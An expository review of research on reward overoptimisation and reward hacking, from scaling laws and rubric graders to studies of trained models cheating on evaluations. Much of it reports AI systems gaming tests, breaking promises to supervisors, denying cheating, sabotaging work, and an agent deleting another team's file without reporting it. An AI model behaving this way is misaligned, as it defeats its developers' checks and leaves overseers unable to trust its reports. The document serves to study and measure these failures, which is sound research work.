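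The formulas also show how far past the peak a system must go before it is worse than when it started. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding ratio is e², or about 7.4. In best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at about 150 draws, still has two-thirds of its peak gain at 60,000, and returns to its starting value at about 24 million. If real systems follow this curve, a designer using best-of-n is much more likely to waste computation than to get an outcome contrary to the goal. But they may not follow it. Gans's model with three replies fell below its starting quality at n = 19.

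Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and exploited the proxy to about the same extent. This seems to conflict with the traffic results, where larger networks did much worse. One possible explanation is that the small traffic networks could not learn the harmful strategy, whereas both language models could already write the text that the proxy overrated. Two sizes are too few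 to support a firm conclusion.

The formula for reinforcement learning suggests a benefit from collecting fresh labels during training. If developers retrain the proxy at k equally spaced stages, each stage covers a distance of d/k, and the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh labels therefore add βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances can be added together, and neither assumption has been tested much.

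*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The earlier formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements served as the gold score, so they evidently overoptimise too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence K can then gain at most σ√(2K), however good the proxy, which helps to explain why the gold score at first rises in proportion to d. If the proxy is learned from M comparisons, the gain is also at most about σ√(2 log 2M). Going from a thousand comparisons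 to a million raises this second limit by only 38 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so that experiment does not show which of the two logarithmic formulas is correct. They used no human labels and trained no policies, but only selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model.

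### How often the goal falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated rewards at random to measure how often performance on the goal rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. They used grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees and random networks of states, all small enough to solve almost exactly. In each run they drew a goal and a second reward, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. For each proxy, they increased optimisation pressure from a random policy to the best policy for that proxy. Performance on the goal fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases.

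That figure counts any fall, however small, and does not measure how often the agent ended up worse than the random policy. It also depends on the mix of environments and proxies, since proxies closer to the goal caused fewer falls. Still, about four-fifths of imperfect proxies in this setting produced no fall.

The explanation uses the geometry of Skalse and colleagues' proof, in which each reward is an arrow in the space of visit counts and the environment limits which counts are possible. An agent that starts well inside the limits can move straight along the proxy's arrow, which also improves the goal if the proxy's and goal's arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a limit, it has to turn and follow that limit, and the new direction may lead away from the goal.

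In a made-up example, a robot has 10 hours to divide between a kitchen and a bathroom. An hour in the kitchen is worth 1 to the household and an hour in the bathroom is worth 3, but the proxy reverses these values. The robot starts with 3 hours in each room and 4 idle hours.

| Stage | Kitchen | Bathroom | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| No idle hours left | 6 | 4 | 22 | 18 |
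| Best policy for the proxy | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

While the robot has idle hours, it increases its proxy reward fastest by adding three kitchen hours for every bathroom hour, and the goal reward also rises. Once the idle hours run out, it can increase the proxy reward only by moving hours from the bathroom to the kitchen. The goal reward ends up below its starting value, even though both rewards increase with more work in either room.

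Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping early. As optimisation continues, the proxy score rises more slowly for each unit of distance moved through the space of visit counts. The designer stops when that rate falls below

sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

where θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between proxy and goal. In the example, the arrow has length 3.16 and the angle is 53 degrees, so the threshold is 2.53. The proxy rises by 3.16 per unit of distance before the turn but only 1.41 after it, so the rule stops the robot at the turn, where the goal is highest. A designer who knew that the angle was below 27 degrees could let the robot continue, because no goal that close to the proxy would fall on the second stretch.

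The rule prevented the fall in every experiment. It also reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as continuing would worsen results on any goal within the angle, even if it would improve them on most. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may offer no protection. It is therefore best suited to cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

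### Must the curve rise and then fall?

People often describe overoptimisation as a single curve, in which the goal improves, peaks and declines. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possibilities for methods such as best-of-n that select among finished outputs:

1. The goal improves throughout.
2. It improves and then declines.
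3. It declines and then improves.
4. It declines from the start.

They also state a theorem that the curve can turn at most once, whatever the true reward, as long as it is bounded and never negative. That is too strong. Suppose a reply is worth 1 if its proxy score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Its average value under best-of-n is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

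Expected quality is 0.41 for one draw, 0.63 for three, 0.29 for 25 and 0.99 for 500, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. Under best-of-n, the curve turns at most once if quality itself turns at most once as the proxy rank increases. Real reward models may often satisfy that condition, but a designer who stops at the first peak is relying on it.

The covariance of proxy and goal determines whether optimisation improves or worsens the goal. Goldilocks' law uses the covariance under the starting policy. When the policy weights each output by its starting probability times e^(λ × proxy score), the covariance under the current policy gives the effect on the goal of each further small increase in λ. The goal keeps improving if this covariance stays positive as λ grows, peaks if it changes from positive to negative, and worsens immediately if it is negative at the beginning. Khalaf and colleagues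 use an equivalent condition to find the best setting for a softened form of best-of-n, which usually but not always picks the output with the highest score.

One experiment used 800 prompts, with 12,600 replies each, to test a method for tuning the search. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true score, and the proxies had 44 million parameters. Where the true score peaked and then fell, tuning the search kept it near the peak. But the tuning needs a sample of true scores, so it cannot help a designer who has only the proxy.

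The covariance is harder to measure for an agent in a simulator. Pan and colleagues recorded 30 runs of each agent and found that proxy and goal usually had a strong positive correlation, even where larger agents did worse on the goal. The main exception was the junction with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. Runs of the same agent probably differ largely because of chance factors that the agent cannot choose, such as how heavy the traffic is. A correlation across those runs is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the agent changed its strategy.

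### Training against rubrics

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single answer that a program can check. Developers increasingly train models for these tasks with rubrics, which list criteria for a good reply to each prompt. A language model grades each reply, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak grader and a strong one. A panel of three leading models provided a separate reference score. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and the strong one on 92 per cent.

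On HealthBench, an external test of medical advice, the score with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end of training, when it reached 0.316. The weak grader also became less reliable as training went on. Of the medical criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A common fault was accepting a reply that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

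Like Gao and colleagues' results, this suggests that a better proxy delays the fall, perhaps beyond the end of training. The strong grader's curve might still turn down with more training. Policy size again made little difference, since models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader at about the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter model.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found larger falls. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with one grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader, about 20 times as expensive, scored the same replies on separate tests. For the largest model, the stronger grader's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and fell to about 28 per cent by step 600, while the training grader's score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent.

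Yang and colleagues then removed a random 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no criterion counted towards the reward every time. This raised the final science score to about 53 per cent. Performance on the goal still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, so the change reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

### A model that stopped answering

Performance can also begin to decline almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hard-coded reward for style (citations, legal jargon and length) that did not reward correct answers. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 7.2 per cent.

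The main cause was missing answers. The model was instructed to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", which it did in 90 per cent of replies before training but only 10.9 per cent afterwards. It was right on 65.7 per cent of the 35 or so questions it still answered, compared with 55.6 per cent before training, but with so few answers the difference could be chance.

Sahoo and Shenk describe the model as learning not to commit to an answer, but many of its replies may have been cut off before the answer line. They limited replies to 256 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), while the reward favoured replies too long to fit. By the second half of training, replies averaged 250 tokens. Under either explanation, the model exploited the reward for length. Running the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had stopped giving answers, but Sahoo and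 Shenk leave that test to future work.

On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45 of a 476-step run. The policy had barely moved from its starting point during this decline, with a KL divergence of only 0.007 nats by step 45. Before training, replies in a more lawyerly style were slightly less likely to be correct, so the covariance rule would predict the decline. The study used a single training run, and 84 questions are too few to determine the precise shape of the curve.

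How bad the outcome looks depends on how the goal counts a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as wrong, whereas the study's "true reward" gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. By that measure, the model's score fell from about 0.10 before training to 0.03 afterwards, a much smaller drop than in accuracy. A lawyer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one would have lost little from the training, because the original model was only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

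### What the "true" score measures

Most of the language-model experiments measure the goal with another proxy. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it cannot capture the gap between the gold labels and what people actually intend. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the true reward plus bias and noise, and notes that nobody can observe the true reward directly. Wahi recommends that studies state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

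The choice of score can reverse a result. Mahmoud and colleagues used strong models as judges to compare the original model with the one trained by the strong grader. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without rubrics preferred the original. Training had made replies more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but the judges without rubrics rated its replies lower on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness.

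Errors in the gold model's scores can bias the results in either direction. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same kinds of output, both scores can rise while quality falls, and the experiment won't detect the decline. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's labels, so their curves cannot show any fault in the gold model. A gold model may also underrate unusual but good outputs, in which case some of the measured decline is not real.

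Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger grader would shift its whole curve up or down but could not make it change direction. They concede that this does not rule out errors that change as the policy changes. They also found other signs of exploitation, including replies that became more uniform and template-like. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. A stronger test would have people compare outputs from the start, peak and end of the same run without knowing which was which.

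## Whether trained models pursue their reward

When researchers test a language model that has finished training, they record its score but normally don't use it to train the model further. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes this point about its own tests in a footnote. If a model cheats on them, it does so because of something it learned earlier, presumably while training on similar tasks. Whether a trained model treats its reward as an exact measure of the goal therefore depends on what it learned in training.

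### How reward changes a policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that an agent trained on reward need not end up aiming at reward. In the methods Turner discusses, the reward enters through the rule that updates the network. Suppose an agent chooses among a few actions, and a number for each action, its preference, sets how likely the agent is to choose it. In the simplest such method, a round of training changes the preference for action a, on average, by

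step size × π(a) × (reward for a − average reward)

where π(a) is the current probability of a. The rule strengthens whatever came before an above-average reward. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or to predict it, and the rule can strengthen only what the agent actually tries.

The cleaning robot earned 10 points for a single clean, 160 for tipping out dirt all day, and 640 for fetching extra dirt. Suppose an untrained robot tips out its bin in one shift in 1,000, fetches dirt in one shift in a million, and otherwise cleans once. Leaving out the step size, the average push towards tipping is 0.001 × 150, or 0.15, and the push towards fetching is about 0.0006. Fetching earns four times as many points, but the push towards tipping is about 240 times as strong because the robot tips out its bin far more often. It may therefore spend a very long time tipping before it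 discovers that fetching earns more.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the robot later works out that it could get reward by pressing the button itself, it has no obvious motive to do so, because training never strengthened any thought about the button. Turner concludes that such agents will probably not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

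The conclusion depends on Turner's definition of a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza. A high score alone would not qualify it. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the environment. A program that searches through possible plans and picks the one with the highest written reward does aim at that reward.

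### A correct reward can teach the wrong aim

If reward only strengthens the behaviour that came before it, an agent can learn the wrong thing from a reward that contains no mistake, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example, from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and co-authors, is an agent rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it used those skills to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

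Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compare this to a medical program that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than whether it showed signs of pneumonia. In both cases the behaviour looked right on the training examples.

A hypothetical case with the cleaning robot shows why the reward cannot determine which aim the agent learns. In every training home, the dirt is in the kitchen and the robot cannot open its bin.

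| What the robot learned to do | In the training homes | Dirt in the bedroom | A bin that opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep floors clean | Cleans the kitchen | Cleans the bedroom | Cleans once |
| Collect points | Cleans the kitchen | Cleans the bedroom | Tips out and collects dirt all day |
| Drive to the kitchen and brush | Cleans the kitchen | Brushes a clean kitchen | Cleans once |

All three robots earn the same points in training. The network and the ease of learning each rule determine which robot the designer gets. The robot that always drives to the kitchen has misgeneralised, but it never exploits the fault in how points are awarded. So training on a faulty reward does not guarantee a system that exploits the fault. A system can also fail to do what the designer wants even when the reward is correct.

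### Harm does not require an aim

Most of the case against faulty proxies holds even if Turner is right, because it depends only on training selecting behaviour that scores highly. The boat in *CoastRunners* circled a lagoon because circling had earned points, and it would have ended up there whether or not it was pursuing points. In the controlled experiments on overoptimisation, best-of-n sampling, which does not train the model, produced the same decline as reinforcement learning.

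OpenAI described a harmless instance in April 2026, in *Where the Goblins Came From*. Its models had started mentioning goblins and similar creatures far more often than anyone had asked for. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "nerdy" personality, which had favoured metaphors about such creatures. The mentions then appeared in conversations where the personality was switched off. A model that was carefully pursuing reward would have had no reason to make them there, so this looks like a habit that training strengthened and that then spread.

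*Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's argument, separates the optimisation that happens in training from what a trained agent does when it acts. Only the second continues after training stops, whereas in people both happen together. Whether a system aims at a high score or has only learned habits affects what it will do in new situations. A system with a learned habit repeats exploits that worked before, while one that aims at a high score can look for exploits that nobody rewarded in training, and may behave well only while it expects to be graded.

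### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure the second tendency, which they call reward-seeking. They define it as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs. A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so researchers can't tell the two apart by watching ordinary behaviour.

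The researchers set the grader's preferences against the users'. They train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and transcripts. One copy learns that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each style appears. If both copies lean towards the style their grader supposedly prefers, the grader has more influence than the users.

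Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. The documents never show an AI acting on a preference, because the model could imitate it. Naming only the grader would have been ambiguous, because a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards and change its style to please them.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, for which the result slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

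They then tested four checkpoints (saved copies) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints more strongly favoured the grader over users, leadership and an invented European law. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents.

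Coding style is harmless, so a further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
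|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Switching the belief multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so most of its change came from learning that honesty was rewarded. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

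This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose behaviour depends on what it thinks earns a high score. The evidence comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked, so a null result on another model would be hard to interpret. Differences between the documents could make the grader look more influential than it is, but that would not explain why its influence grew.

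The result is compatible with the mechanism Turner described. The rubbish robot had no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model has learned from a lot of text about tests and graders. In evaluations of reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. If such reasoning comes before a high score, the same update rule strengthens it. The study does not test whether a model values reward for its own sake. Its measure counts a model as equally reward-seeking whether it wants approval as an end or seeks approval to avoid being modified.

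Some of the tendency may also not appear in a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, where researchers found internal signals that tracked how easy an environment was to exploit. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

Reward-seeking may be harder to remove than goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin around during training lowers the score of an agent that only runs to the right, so training corrects it. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets a high score however the tasks vary. More varied training would then make no difference, unless what the grader rewards sometimes differs from what the developers want and the developers can tell which one the model followed.

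### Whether cheating spreads

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated routinely. The average gap in favour of the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the increase suggests a tendency broader than those exploits. But the gap in Kimi K2.5 stayed small, so a model can evidently learn to cheat without becoming strongly reward-seeking.

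Anthropic had reported a more worrying kind of spread in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes, and as it learned to exploit them, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work or cooperating with someone who had harmful aims. The main experiments used only tasks with loopholes, mostly ones the model found hard to solve honestly, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary training. Telling the model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable greatly reduced the spread, perhaps because cheating no longer meant defying its developers. Højmark and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy, since later work found that it can still generalise badly.

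*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found a narrower effect using a set of 8,993 model-written tasks. After training on examples of reward hacking that did minor harm, a model hacked the reward in far more of the tasks where doing so was seriously harmful. The prompts described how the reward would be calculated, which made the opportunity to hack it unusually obvious.

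### How often current models cheat

Cheating on a test is easier to count than reward-seeking, but the count is weaker evidence of why a model behaved as it did. In 2025 METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

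After o3 had proposed one such plan, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so misunderstanding may explain part of the behaviour but not all of it. Adding an instruction not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When the prompt presented the work as research with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR thought the model could probably tell the scenario was artificial. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a comparable way, although testers had a financial incentive to score well on its tasks.

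METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June of the following year and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. It didn't give a percentage, but it showed how the cheating affected its results. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

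| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the resulting estimate had a 95 per cent interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The highest figure would have given a worse idea of the model's ability than the standard method does, so here the cheating damaged the measurement itself. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

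The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 62.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences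 between the leading models mean little.

The figure of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash is its average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. Faisal describes it as the share of scenarios in which the model cheated, but that would be 15.7 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8 per cent, so a model with a low average may still cheat fairly often in one situation.

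In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This did damage beyond the test score, and the outcome was contrary to the goal when compared with doing nothing. METR, by contrast, called the cheating it saw in 2025 relatively benign because it was easy to spot. A rate of cheating that counts harmful and relatively benign cases equally is a poor measure of how much harm a model would do.

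### Why the rates differ so much

How honest a model looks can depend on the test. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, but in 34 per cent of peralice's runs when the prompt did not mention a benchmark.

Opportunity probably accounts for much of the variation. As a rough approximation,

cheating rate = share of runs with a loophole the model finds × chance that it uses the loophole

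Suppose a model uses 35 per cent of the loopholes it finds. If it finds one in 2 per cent of runs, it cheats in 0.7 per cent of runs. If it finds one in every run, it cheats in 35 per cent, though it is equally willing to cheat. METR suggests that a difference in how easily o3 could find loopholes helps to explain its two figures for the model, because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, which makes an honest solution less likely to succeed, and METR used different software to run the model.

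Evaluators can control a model's opportunities to exploit a task by planting loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes that a program can detect to an established set of coding tasks, and varies how much the prompt reveals about the loopholes. Evaluators can then test whether a general warning prevents exploits it does not name. The measured rate is how often a model exploits a loophole when one is available, which should be higher than its rate in ordinary work.

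Published rates of cheating can also be too low because detection methods miss cases. METR compared two methods on runs by an earlier Claude model. Inspecting unusually high scores found three cases, and asking another model to review transcripts found four, including two of the same ones. If the methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2, or 6, so both methods missed about one case, though these numbers are very small. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model used as a judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and that hidden extra tests added little. Evaluators may disagree about ambiguous cases, such as o3's attempt to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available, which METR counted as cheating.

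A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as Fable 5.2 apparently did when peralice's prompt mentioned a benchmark. If the model recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, the 4.1 per cent figure may understate what it would do elsewhere. This is a guess, because the tasks also differed and recognising a test can make cheating more or less likely. METR notes that a model might cheat more if it thinks the task is a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

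OpenAI's models had the highest rate of detected cheating in METR's tests in June 2026 and the lowest in Gray Swan's five months later. The tests are too different to show how much the models improved. METR had warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also favours cheating that the monitor misses. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, and said that much cleaner behaviour in later models could increase its concern. Planted loopholes would help to check whether cheating has declined, because their use can be detected without relying on a monitor's judgement or the model's admission. A model that recognised the loopholes as a test could still avoid them.

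## Treating the reward as uncertain and limiting its optimisation

The case against hard optimisation assumes that the optimiser treats its reward as an exact statement of the goal. Whether a trained neural network does so depends on what it learned. The designer of a program that plans explicitly can make it treat the written reward as evidence about the goal, so that doubts about the reward affect its plans. Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and limit how hard the program searches for high-reward plans.

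### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from how people write rewards. A designer has certain situations in mind, and keeps a reward if it makes the robot behave well in them. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and poor evidence of what the designer wants elsewhere. The method turns this into a probability:

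P(written reward | goal) ∝ exp(β × average goal score of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. If β is 0, the designer picks a reward at random. If β is large, the designer almost always picks one of the best available. The robot then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × the same average) / Z(goal)

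Z(goal) sums the exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(goal) stops a goal from looking likely just because it gives every behaviour a high score.

In a made-up example, each cell of dirt a robot crosses is worth −1 to the designer. Each cell of grass is worth either −1 or −3, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. The training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. The designer can write a reward that favours either route, and chooses the one that favours dirt. If grass is worth −3 per cell, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12, so with β = 1 the designer would choose this reward 99.8 per cent of the time. If grass is worth −1 per cell, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the designer would choose it 12 per cent of the time. The robot should now be about 89 per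 cent sure that grass is worth −3 per cell.

Suppose the robot also considers goals in which entering a lava cell loses 1 point or 100 points. The training map has no lava, so no reward could have sent the robot into it, and the size of the penalty has no effect on the formula. The robot's initial belief about the penalty therefore does not change, whatever value the written reward gives lava.

### Planning for the least favourable goal

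Uncertainty about the goal is not enough to make a robot cautious. If the robot maximises its average score over all the goals it considers possible, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that its goal was the average of them. Suppose the robot thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that its goal penalises lava. It can reach a target by crossing two cells of dirt and two of lava, or by taking a longer route across ten cells of dirt.

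| Route | Score if lava is like dirt | Score if lava is costly | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | −202 | −8 | −202 |
| Round it | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises its average score across the possible goals crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample possible goals and choose the path with the best worst-case score. This robot goes round the lava, so it scores 6 points less than it would by crossing whenever the lava turns out to be harmless.

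Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose path 1 scores either 5 points more than path 2 or 1 point less, depending on the goal. If path 2 counts as zero, path 1 has a worst case of −1, so the robot takes path 2. If path 1 counts as zero, path 2 has a worst case of −5, so the robot takes path 1. Using the starting position as zero makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is, which is safe but useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by using the robot's average behaviour in training as the reference. They suspect this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps.

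### Results in Lavaland

They tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. In the test maps, 5 per cent of the cells were lava, a possibility the designer had forgotten. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the two simpler versions, the robot's sensors reported types of terrain directly. One version tested an omission, since the reward's value for lava had never mattered in training. The other tested reward hacking, using two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed in the test, where one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava if its reward relied on the second sensor. Inverse reward design gave equal weight to rewards based on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a target that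 both sensors registered as one. The method reliably reduced both kinds of failure.

The harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer derived a reward from examples of dirt, grass and targets only. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the reward was a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

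The maps are small, and the inference requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, which would be slow in a complex environment. The method also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random, so it would produce wrong inferences if the designer consistently forgot the same kind of thing.

Performance suffers mainly because the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect asking the designer questions to be the key to solving this. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined questions with cautious planning. The program collects a batch of maps and offers a few candidate rewards. For each map, the designer picks the reward that produces the best behaviour. The program then updates its estimate of the intended reward before moving to the next batch, which may contain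 new terrain. Liampas reports that this method learned the goal more accurately and efficiently than earlier versions and adapted quickly to new terrain. The questions take up the designer's time, though, and the answers help only if the designer can recognise good behaviour.

### A robot with an off switch

Uncertainty about the goal can also give a robot a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

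Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The table gives the average value of each choice, depending on how likely the robot thinks the plan is to be good.

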